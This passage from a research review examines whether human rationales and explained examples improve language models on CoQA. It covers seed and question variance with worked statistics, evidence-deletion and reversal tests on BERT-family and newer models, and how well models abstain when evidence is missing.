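| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Sarcasm | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 80.1 |
| Logic | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 90.0 |
| Causes | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Maths | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 76.8 |

With explained examples, the models scored more than 20 points higher than with plain ones on both the sarcasm and logic datasets, which account for almost 90% of the average gain across all six datasets. But telling the models to think step by step, without showing them any explanations, also raised their scores on these two, by 19 and 29 points respectively. They scored 5 and 9 points higher with explained examples than with this instruction. On maths, they did worse with explained examples than with the instruction alone.

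On ECQA and e-SNLI, having the model write out its reasoning before answering made almost no difference. These are also the only datasets with human explanations, which barely changed the averages either. The effects of the explanations and the written reasoning can't be separated, because no test paired unexplained examples with an instruction to explain before answering.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared prompts with and without worked examples, though only on maths. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. After the team corrected a problem with the scoring, strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B did about as well or better without examples. Before the correction, examples had seemed to help recent models, mainly because they led models to finish in a way that the scoring program could read. The program took the last number in the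 output as the answer, whereas the prompt told models to put their answer in a box.

Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still benefited from the examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supply steps that these models struggle to produce on their own. For the stronger Qwen2.5 models, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most tests. Each result comes from a single run, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

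### Step-by-step prompts on CoQA

Rangapur and Rangapur appear to be the only researchers who have compared step-by-step prompts with other prompts on tasks that include CoQA. They tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Mixtral and an earlier ChatGPT with no examples, with three examples, and with step-by-step prompting. None of the prompts used human rationales. They show the comparison in a chart and state only that GPT-4 and Claude did best in each setting, so their paper doesn't establish whether step-by-step prompting raised or lowered CoQA scores.

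Their other figures also call for caution. They report an average BLEU score of 0.79, but in their table the five chatbots score between 0.04 and 0.09 on CoQA and even lower on the other three datasets. Low scores are expected when chatbots answer in full sentences and the human answers are one or two words long. Any step-by-step reasoning left in the scored text would lower the scores further without making the answers less correct.

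For similar reasons, researchers often discourage models from showing their reasoning on these tasks. Alushi and colleagues told models not to explain their reasoning on DoQA and QuAC, two other conversational datasets. For CoQA, they told models to answer strictly from the given context.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the effect on CoQA would depend on the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared step-by-step and direct answers on 25 tasks. Step-by-step answers raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it on some tasks. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning reduced F1 by 4.8 points on film reviews and 3.6 on product reviews, where a model only has to judge the writer's opinion, but raised it by 2.0 points on a harder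 emotion-recognition test.

Most CoQA questions are simple in this sense, because the answer is a few words in the passage. A model that discusses the passage before answering may also misread it. In one of Ye and Durrett's examples, the passage gives a manga series 24 volumes, but InstructGPT's explanation gives it 64, a figure from a sentence about another series. Counting questions such as "How many?" are more likely to benefit from explanations, but they are rare.

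### Models that already reason before answering

Many models from 2025 and 2026 write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. None of the four models that Dhaini and colleagues tested does this. They also used o3-mini, which does, but only to write explanations.

Worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each new problem, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones to the prompt, along with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Every model did worse, including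 the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues found that the models copied steps from problems that only looked similar, or failed to adapt a useful method. One new problem ruled out choosing three chairs in a row. The example was about forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the model wrongly ruled out any two neighbouring chairs.

The examples did help when the model first compared the two problems, drew general advice from the example, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with this method. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already moved away from worked examples for their reasoning models. DeepSeek evaluated its models without them, and OpenAI's guidance recommends against step-by-step prompts.

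*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) is more favourable. Given explained examples from a dataset, reasoning models did better than other models of similar size. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show that the examples helped the reasoning models.

Nobody appears to have given reasoning models human-explained examples for reading comprehension. Such examples might do less harm than they do in maths, since a one-sentence explanation about Cotton contains few steps to copy. They would probably also help little, because these models already work through the passage themselves. The models can't work out how briefly CoQA's annotators liked to answer, but an example without an explanation shows that just as well.

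## How much scores vary between runs

Rationale tagging raised RoBERTa's score on CoQA from 89.5 to 90.0, but two runs of the same model might differ by that much anyway. Researchers can check by repeating the runs with and without tagging and measuring how much the scores vary. However, an experiment has several sources of random variation, and repeated runs don't capture all of them.

### Where chance enters

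Training involves two kinds of random choice. A pre-trained model such as RoBERTa always starts with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but any layer that researchers add, such as the output for tagging rationales, starts with random ones. The order of the training examples is also random, and it affects the final model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats the variation from each source as a separate quantity. To measure the variation from one source, researchers train several copies of a model that differ only in that source and take the standard deviation of the final scores. Fine-tuning studies often change both the starting weights and the order with a single seed.

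A prompted model needs no further training, but its accuracy can vary with the choice and order of the solved examples in the prompt. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders, and tested them on topic classification, general knowledge and maths. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.3 points between sets and 2.0 points between orders of the same set. The figures were 3.9 and 2.8 for Llama 3 8B, and 2.0 and 2.3 for GPT-5 nano. Explanations may make order matter more. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, adding more explained examples increased the effect of their order on reasoning tasks.

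The model's answers can also vary between runs. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that two runs can differ even at temperature 0, because small rounding differences in the hardware and software can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

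Scores also vary because the test questions are only a sample of the questions people could have asked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if both models always gave the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily put the lower-scoring model ahead, because the number of correct answers typically varies by about five from one set to the next.

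| Source of variation | Do repeated seeds capture it? |
|---|---|
| Starting weights of new layers | Yes, if each seed means a new training run |
| Order of the training data | Yes, if each seed means a new training run |
| Choice and order of prompt examples | Only if the seed also picks and orders them |
| Random sampling of the output | Yes, if the model answers again with each seed |
| Questions in the test set | No, unless each seed draws new questions |

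A paper that reports "five seeds" may have measured any of these kinds of variation. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, uses software to generate its questions, so each of its 20 seeds could produce a new set. CoQA's questions are fixed, so running more seeds can't show how a model would do on other questions.

### How many runs a half-point gain needs

Suppose that a model's CoQA score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds (an invented figure), and that researchers train it five times with rationales and five times without. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is how much that difference would typically vary if they repeated the whole experiment, is

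standard error = s × √(2/n) = 0.3 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.19

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs per condition. A 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side, or 0.44 points. (The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of s.) A measured gain of 0.5 would then have an interval from 0.06 to 0.94, which just excludes zero.

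With three runs per condition, the standard error is 0.24 and the multiplier rises to 2.8, so the interval extends 0.68 points either side of the measured gain. The same half-point gain could be anything from a loss of 0.18 points to a gain of 1.18. With one run per condition, the researchers couldn't estimate s. Even if they knew it was 0.3, the interval would extend 0.83 points either side.

Five runs may also miss a real gain. If the true gain were half a point, an experiment of this size would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 60% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use a standard formula for the number of runs per condition that gives a 90% chance of detecting a gain:

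n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / gain)²

For a half-point gain and a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives eight runs per condition. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it would give 31.

These calculations depend heavily on s, which a few runs can't estimate precisely. If three runs give a standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9.

### Using the same seeds in both conditions

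A seed may happen to give a data order that suits the model. If both conditions use that seed, both scores go up, and much of the luck cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. They can then analyse the five differences instead of the ten separate scores. The standard error becomes

standard error = s × √(2(1 − r)/n)

where r is the correlation between the two conditions' scores across seeds. If r is 0.8, the standard error in the five-run example falls from 0.19 to 0.08, and the interval shrinks from 0.44 to 0.24 points either side.

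If r is zero, analysing the differences widens the interval to 0.53 points. The standard error doesn't change, but five differences give a poorer estimate of the spread than ten separate scores. With five seeds, sharing them narrows the interval only when r is above about 0.3.

The seed also has to produce the same random choices in both conditions. It may not do so with rationale tagging, because creating random starting weights for the extra layer uses up random numbers and can change the data order. Researchers can avoid this by setting separate seeds for the weights and the data order.

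Sharing seeds between models doesn't usually help when their answers are sampled at random. As Wang points out, each model's sampled answers to a question are interchangeable, so there is no reason to match one model's third answer with another model's third answer.

### The choice of questions

CoQA's development set has 7,983 questions about 500 passages. If every answer were simply right or wrong and the questions were independent, a score near 90 would have a standard error of

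√(0.9 × 0.1 / 7,983) ≈ 0.0034

or 0.34 points. This is an upper limit for independent questions, because, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes, the formula tends to overstate the error for measures such as F1 that give partial credit.

But CoQA's questions aren't independent. A model that loses track of who is visiting Jessica may get several questions in a row wrong, so 16 questions about one passage tell researchers less than 16 questions about different passages. With passages of equal length, grouping multiplies the standard error by

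√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between scores on the same passage. With 16 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the standard error rises by about a third, from 0.34 to 0.44.

The true correlation between questions on the same passage could be much higher. Miller measured how much grouping questions by passage raised the standard error on two reading comprehension tests, using Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the increase was only about 10%. On DROP, which has about 16 per passage, as CoQA does, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The DROP result implies a correlation of about 0.5, which would give a standard error of about one point on CoQA.

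These figures apply to a single model's score. A gain is easier to measure, because both conditions answer the same questions and a hard passage lowers both scores. If r is now the correlation between the two conditions' scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference, leaving grouping aside, is

0.34 × √(2(1 − r))

If two scores were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.48. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this standard error is usually about the same as that of one model's score, which is 0.34 here. The same model's results with and without rationales should be more closely correlated than those of most pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be 0.21.

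The average scores with and without rationales aren't enough to tell whether a gain is luck, because that also depends on how many answers changed. Half a point on CoQA is about 40 questions. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, and that rationales correct 140 answers but spoil 100. The standard error of the net change is about √(140 + 100), or 15 questions, so a gain of 40 is unlikely to be luck. If rationales correct 440 answers and spoil 400, the net gain is still 40, but the standard error is 29, so the result is unconvincing.

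Researchers who want to know whether rationales help on new passages after a new training run need to account for variation across both questions and seeds. An interval based on only one holds the other fixed. As a rough guide, standard errors of 0.19 from seeds and 0.21 from questions combine to √(0.19² + 0.21²), or 0.28. A difference of half a point is then less than two standard errors, although it is more than two when either source is considered alone.

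### Repeated answers from the same model

Several recent studies have measured how much a model's score changes when it answers the same questions again. *Jais 3* (2026) tested each version of an Arabic-centred model three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but on a test with only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. In *LongR* (2026), one version of Qwen3-8B scored 36.2, 37.8 and 35.8 on questions about long documents.

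Scores vary most on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each. On two maths competitions with 30 and 40 questions, the standard deviations were between 5 and 15 points, while on a set of 500 maths problems most were below two. The OpenRS models were reported to improve by 10 to 15% over the model they started from, but Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran them and found no significant improvement. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) compared 16 seeds and found that a small model with a lucky seed sometimes matched or beat a larger one.

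Longer outputs also give runs more chances to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues tested models on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs per set-up. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation. An early difference of one token could lead a model to a different solution. CoQA answers are usually only a few words long, so they give runs fewer chances to diverge. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of video understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B's standard deviations at temperature 0 were only 0.09 to 0.42 points.

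Randomness in sampling the model's answers should have little effect on CoQA's average score, because the random variation is independent between questions and mostly cancels out over thousands of them. Researchers can reduce it further by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results, but this doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, and adding more answers can cut it by at most two thirds overall.

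The error from the choice of questions can be far larger than the variation between seeds. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 models 432 simple logic questions about shapes, three times each. One small model, gemma-1.1-2b-it, averaged 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points between runs and a 95% interval of 2.72 points either side. Such an interval extends about two standard errors either side, so the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, roughly ten times the standard deviation between runs.

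Even that interval is too narrow, because its margin of 2.72 points either side was calculated as if the three runs gave 1,296 independent answers, when there were only 432 questions. Using 432 gives a margin of about 4.7 points, and the true margin may be wider still, because the questions are four versions of the same 108. This model was also one of the most stable. Others had standard deviations of up to 1.9 points between runs, or 2.8 when they had to reason before answering.

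### Repeated training

Variation between training runs is harder to average away, because one unlucky run can affect answers throughout the test. Researchers have known since at least 2020 that BERT and similar models are sensitive to the random seed used in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a 2022 review of 85 papers that found risky uses of seeds in more than half of them. Twenty-four of the papers used only one fixed seed.

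Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, the standard deviation was 0.24 points. On MultiRC, one of the datasets that Carton and colleagues used to test highlights, it was 12.2 points, and the average score was 79.0%. Four runs at about 85% and one at 55% would produce these figures, so scores may usually vary little, and the main risk may be an occasional failed run.

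Runs with similar scores can also give different answers. On BoolQ, two runs with different seeds had almost the same score but disagreed on about 5% of questions. At that rate, a new seed alone would change about 400 answers on CoQA's development set. A researcher who compared one run with rationales to one without could therefore find many answers that the rationales seemed to have corrected.

Newer and larger models can have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned Qwen3.6, a model with about 35 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The seed set the data order and the starting values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. The range was 7.7 points, larger than any of the differences between training methods that they had been trying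 to explain. By their formula, they would have needed about 11 runs per condition to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points.

The low score was partly due to formatting. In that run, 41% of the model's responses lacked the answer line requested in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. A similar failure could lower a model's score by many points on CoQA, where F1 depends on the wording of the answer.

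When the training set is small, scores also depend on which examples are in it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-3B on 48 or 128 examples from StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, two question-answering datasets that are not conversational. They trained it to write either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, and used three seeds to choose the training examples. The reported variation was 0.4 to 4.5 points without explanations and 0.5 to 4.8 points with them.

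Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with four question formats, which gives 16 comparisons in all. Explanations lowered the average score in 11, raised it in four and made no difference in one. If the reported variation is a standard deviation, only three of the 16 differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. Two are losses of about eight points on StrategyQA, and the other is a gain of 1.9 points on OpenBookQA.

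### What a convincing comparison reports

The score for every seed is more useful than an average because it shows whether a gain depends on one run. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of getting answers to maths problems and reports gains of 3.51, 1.68, 1.74, 1.68 and 1.69 points across five seeds. The average is 2.06, but four of the gains are close to 1.7 and the first is unusually high. An average would also hide the kind of failure that may explain the 12-point spread Dhaini and colleagues found for Llama 70B with human explanations.

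The difference in score between two conditions needs its own interval. Readers often check instead whether the two scores' separate intervals overlap, which can miss a real gain because it ignores that both scores come from the same questions. For CoQA, the interval should also account for the grouping of questions by passage. Publishing the score on each question lets others calculate this interval, and a paper should say which sources of variation its own interval covers.

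Both conditions also need the same amount of tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained the smaller T5-large once with each of the four question formats, and their StrategyQA results show how much the choice of format can matter (accuracy in percent):

| Question format | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-T5 | 64.4 | 61.1 | −3.3 |
| Infilling | 62.5 | 67.0 | +4.6 |
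| QA-simple | 61.4 | 62.5 | +1.1 |
| T5-like | 62.5 | 60.3 | −2.2 |

The apparent gain is 4.6 points with the infilling format alone, 2.6 points when comparing the best format in each condition, and 0.1 points when averaging over all four formats. Choosing the format on the test questions, as was done here, favours whichever condition had the luckiest run. A fairer method is to try the same number of settings in each condition, choose the best on separate data, then run the chosen settings with new seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues similarly recommend tuning each model separately, then keeping its settings fixed and using at least ten seeds on small tests.

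Results for every model family matter because a single family can show a gain by chance. If rationales had no effect and researchers tested six families, each with a 95% interval, the chance that at least one would show a significant gain is about 14%, assuming the results are independent. A paper that reported only that family would be misleading, even if it used five seeds and calculated the interval correctly.

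## What the gains show about a model's reasoning

A model that answers more questions correctly with human rationales hasn't necessarily reasoned better. The gain has four possible explanations.

A rationale may raise accuracy by showing the model where to look. "She was turning 80" picks out one sentence about Jessica, so the model has less text to search, even if it reads no better than before. A rationale may also reveal the answer, as ECQA's explanations often do. In training, rationales may stabilise learning and so make the model less likely to overfit, or memorise its training examples instead of learning the task. They may also improve the model's inference. For example, a model trained on explanations of how people count visitors might get better at counting in new passages.

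For each pair of explanations, there is a test in which they predict different results:

| Explanations to separate | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look, or giving the answer away | Compare questions whose answer is in the rationale with questions like "How many?", whose answer isn't | Knowing where to look helps with both; copying helps only with answers the rationale contains |
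| Where to look, or steadier training | Train with highlights on randomly chosen sentences | Only a gain from steadier training survives |
| Where to look, or better inference | Give the models trained with and without rationales nothing but the evidence | Only a gain from better inference survives |
| Giving the answer away, or steadier training | Withhold the rationales from the test questions | Only a gain from steadier training survives |
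| Giving the answer away, or better inference | Supply the rationale but hide the question | The model still answers correctly only if the rationale gives the answer away |
| Steadier training, or better inference | Scramble the words of the training explanations | Only a gain from steadier training survives |

Several explanations can be true at once, in which case a test will remove only part of the gain.

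A higher score with a supplied rationale is consistent with all four explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. Given the rationale "she was turning 80", one model might work out that "she" is Jessica, while another returns the only number in the text. Both answer "80". Changing the number to 81 wouldn't distinguish the models either, because both would answer "81". Adding Annie's age to the rationale would be more revealing, because the second model would then have two numbers to choose from. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.

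### Deleting the evidence

In 2022, in work later published in *Computational Linguistics*, Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, in two sizes each, on CoQA. They then removed every sentence containing part of the human rationale. All six models could answer "unknown", which is the correct answer if the evidence is gone.

Later sentences sometimes repeat the evidence. In one passage, a girl called Sandy says her father has lost his job, and her friend mentions it again later. So before deleting anything, the team cut off each passage after the rationale.

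The models copy most of their answers from the passage, so they couldn't have repeated an answer that was no longer there. If the deletion removed the answer, the team put it back at the end of the passage, without the rest of its sentence. For example, a passage saying that Alan works in an office and goes to a nearby park after work became "Alan works in an office. park."

The scores below compare the models' replies with the original answers, so a low score is better once the evidence has gone:

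| Model | Exact match, evidence present | Exact match, evidence deleted | F1, evidence present | F1, evidence deleted | "Unknown" replies after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 77.2 | 55.6 | 2.0 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 80.8 | 55.5 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 86.8 | 59.9 | 22.4 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 82.1 | 53.5 | 14.0 |
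| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 85.6 | 48.1 | 31.7 |

The models still gave the original answer in 44% to 58% of cases. Two InstructGPT models from OpenAI, which had no training on CoQA and received the passage, the last two turns and the question in a prompt, did so in 46.4% and 28.0% of cases. These exact match figures are probably too low, because InstructGPT can give the same answer in different words.

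Learning to find the evidence did not ensure that a model depended on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, but not XLNet, to tag the rationales. If tagging made models rely on the evidence, deleting it should have affected BERT and RoBERTa most. But XLNet-large lost the most points and answered "unknown" most often. BERT hardly ever answered "unknown", even though the tags feed into its choice of that answer.

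XLNet also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that tagging made models less reliant on evidence. To isolate the effect of tagging, researchers could train the same model with and without the tagging loss and run the deletion test on both versions.

### Is the deletion test fair?

Putting the answer back makes the test harder to interpret, because a stray word at the end of a passage stands out. On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large's exact match rose from 64.5 to 70.0 when the evidence was removed and the answer was added by itself at the end. When Chaturvedi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an ordinary sentence around the answer, the score fell to 18.4. On CoQA, the same change reduced the two RoBERTa models' scores from 51.1 to 28.2 and from 55.7 to 32.0. RoBERTa therefore seemed to ignore the evidence largely because it was responding to the stray words.

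BERT and XLNet still scored between 42 and 46 with the natural sentences, and some of the models' answers had no justification. One passage had stated that Dhaka was twice the capital of a province. After that statement was deleted, the only "twice" was in a new sentence about reading a book twice. RoBERTa-base still answered "twice" when asked how many times Dhaka had been the capital.

In other cases, the remaining text made the original answer a sensible guess. One conversation established that a woman at the door was carrying something, and the next question was "What?" The altered passage ended with "paper carrier bag" and mentioned nothing else she could be carrying, so many people would have given the same answer as BERT. A reader who only guessed on CoQA's yes/no questions would get roughly a tenth of all questions right. The study has no human scores on the altered passages, so it's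 unclear how far below 44% a careful reader would have scored.

The models also had few examples from which to learn to answer "unknown", because only 1.26% of the training questions were unanswerable. To test this objection, the team trained the models again on both the original passages and versions with the evidence deleted, for which the correct answer was "unknown". On new passages with the evidence deleted, the models answered "unknown" 93% to 95% of the time. Their F1 on the ordinary questions changed by between −3.2 and +0.9 points. So the models could learn to detect missing evidence, but they hadn't learned to do so from normal training on CoQA.

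Some of the retrained models had partly learned to detect the stray words instead. When the answer reappeared in a natural sentence, the RoBERTa models still replied "unknown" more than 90% of the time, but XLNet did so only 69% to 74% of the time and BERT 46% to 52%.

### Reversing the evidence

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Chaturvedi and colleagues took 275 of CoQA's yes/no questions and rewrote the rationale for each so that the correct answer switched. They didn't need to put any words back, and the models didn't need to say "unknown". The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that were wrong after the change, calculated from the other figures:

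| Model | Correct, original text (%) | Correct, reversed text (%) | Correct on both (%) | Failed to switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 47 |
| BERT-large | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 | 39 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8 | 61.8 | 47.6 | 42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 29 |
| XLNet-base | 85.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 39 |
| XLNet-large | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 34 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 39 |
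| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 40 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points for the fine-tuned models and by 27 and 33 points for InstructGPT. The drop understates the problem, because a model that gives the same answer after the change is marked correct whenever that answer was originally wrong. BERT-base failed to switch almost half of the answers it had originally got right.

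Some failures may be excusable. For example, one question is whether a house was broken into. In the original text, a door was apparently kicked in. In the edited version, the door was open and the killers may have been invited in, which makes "no" likely but not certain. Only about 25 of the 275 edits just added or removed a word like "not". Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the models generally handled these, but RoBERTa-large missed six, roughly a quarter, which is close to its overall failure rate.

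Retraining on deleted passages did not significantly change results on the reversal test. The models had learned to respond when evidence was absent, but were no better at basing their answers on the content of the evidence they were given.

Models also sometimes found the evidence but misinterpreted it in an earlier study of CoQA. In *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci trained base-sized models to answer questions and tag rationales. RoBERTa scored 81.2 F1 overall, but 72.9 when the answer was part of a negated phrase and 40.1 when it was a whole number from one to five, which usually requires counting. In one children's story, cereal is winning a race in a bowl of milk. Asked who was a good swimmer, BERT named a human character. When the researchers changed "cereal" to "Mark", BERT answered correctly. The sentence was in the same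 place both times, so the error came from BERT's bias toward naming a person as the swimmer.

### Scrambled explanations

The best evidence that rationales can make training more stable comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained Mistral 7B to rate conversations with and without machine-written explanations. The model's error on test conversations stayed stable with explanations, but without them it often began to rise after the first pass through the training data, a sign of overfitting.

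The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words to see whether the content mattered. Real explanations had reduced the squared error of the naturalness ratings on CoQA's conversations from 0.0194 to 0.0139. The error was about 0.018 with words drawn at random from all the explanations, and about 0.017 with words drawn only from explanations of the same rating. Random words thus produced roughly a fifth to a third of the improvement, even though they made no sense as sentences.

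Random words from a dictionary helped on some of the datasets but not on CoQA. This is evidence against Shah and colleagues' suggestion that the extra words act as noise that prevents overfitting, because any extra text should then have helped on CoQA too. The scrambled explanations still contained relevant vocabulary. A word like "robotic" probably appears more often in explanations of low ratings, so the model may have learned something about the ratings from the words alone.

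The results come from a single pass through the training data, with no measure of variation between seeds. They show that part of a gain in rating conversations can remain when the explanations no longer make sense, but they don't show how much of a gain in answering CoQA's questions would remain.

### Do current models notice missing evidence?

Newer models use the text they are given. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested models on questions about Mexican regulations. The models got 97% to 100% of the questions right with the relevant text and 16% to 36% without it. No model got a question wrong with the text that it had got right without it.

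But a model that uses evidence may still fail to detect when it is missing. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a GPT model handled 97% of answerable questions correctly in multi-turn conversations, but only 41% of unanswerable ones. In the MTRAG-UN conversations, Rosenthal and colleagues found that most models did worse on unanswerable questions, but that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models often responded that they lacked the information. This was an improvement on the previous version of the test, in which no model handled such questions well.

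Anthropic's models have improved too. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts that refer to missing context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They made two versions of each puzzle, deleting a random example from the first and, from the second, an example chosen to damage as many questions as possible. In 46 puzzles, the second deletion removed a word that some question needed and that appeared nowhere else.

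The models were instructed to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if these weren't enough. Of the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on none, Gemini on two and Claude on 21, not counting puzzles on which the model had also abstained with all the examples present. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after damaging ones, so it wasn't reliably detecting the damage.

Average scores fell only slightly, which is unsurprising because most questions in a puzzle didn't depend on the missing example. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 70% to 90% after the removal of an example that Gemini itself, when asked, judged essential. The puzzles and their answers are public, so the models may have memorised some of them. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so a rise like this could also be chance. A model can also sometimes work out a missing word from related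 words in the other examples.

Models may still answer when their internal states indicate that information is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open models to detect unanswerable questions. When a classifier trained on one set of passages was given an answerable and an unanswerable question from another set, it ranked the unanswerable one higher 77% to 90% of the time. But classifiers trained on single questions failed to detect when a conversation had supplied enough information to answer.

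Explicit reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from answering questions that lack necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may recognise that information is missing, continue reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models from six families were worse than people at abstaining and wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. A comparison with versions of the same models without reasoning training suggested that this training was the cause.

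### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the evidence had no effect. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, improved on the deletion test by adding a control. For each question, they deleted a sentence that supported the answer and, separately, an equally long sentence that didn't, so any difference in effect can't be due to the amount of text removed. They tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions that require several facts.

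In 63% to 78% of early test cases, neither deletion changed the answer. On a dataset that includes officially unanswerable versions of its texts, about one in five correct answers stayed the same when the unanswerable version replaced the original.

Lei and Liu then looked at the answers the models didn't give. They compared the scores a model gave to every possible first token, with and without the deleted sentence:

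shift = 1 − correlation between the two sets of scores

When the answer stayed the same, the shift was larger for the supporting sentence than for the control in 82.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the evidence had affected the model even though its answer didn't change. The drop in the probability of the original answer, a more obvious measure, was larger for the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of cases.

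This limits what the CoQA deletion test can show. Chaturvedi and colleagues infer that the rationale didn't cause the models' answers. Their results show that the rationale often wasn't necessary, but a model could have used it when it was present and guessed when it was missing.

Changing the answer isn't always right either. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models on choosing the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. If candidate B has both, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority. The models got only 46.7% of such cases right, compared with 93.1% when the answer should have changed. They often dropped a conclusion when one reason for it was withdrawn, even though another reason still supported it. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7%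 to 74.5%.

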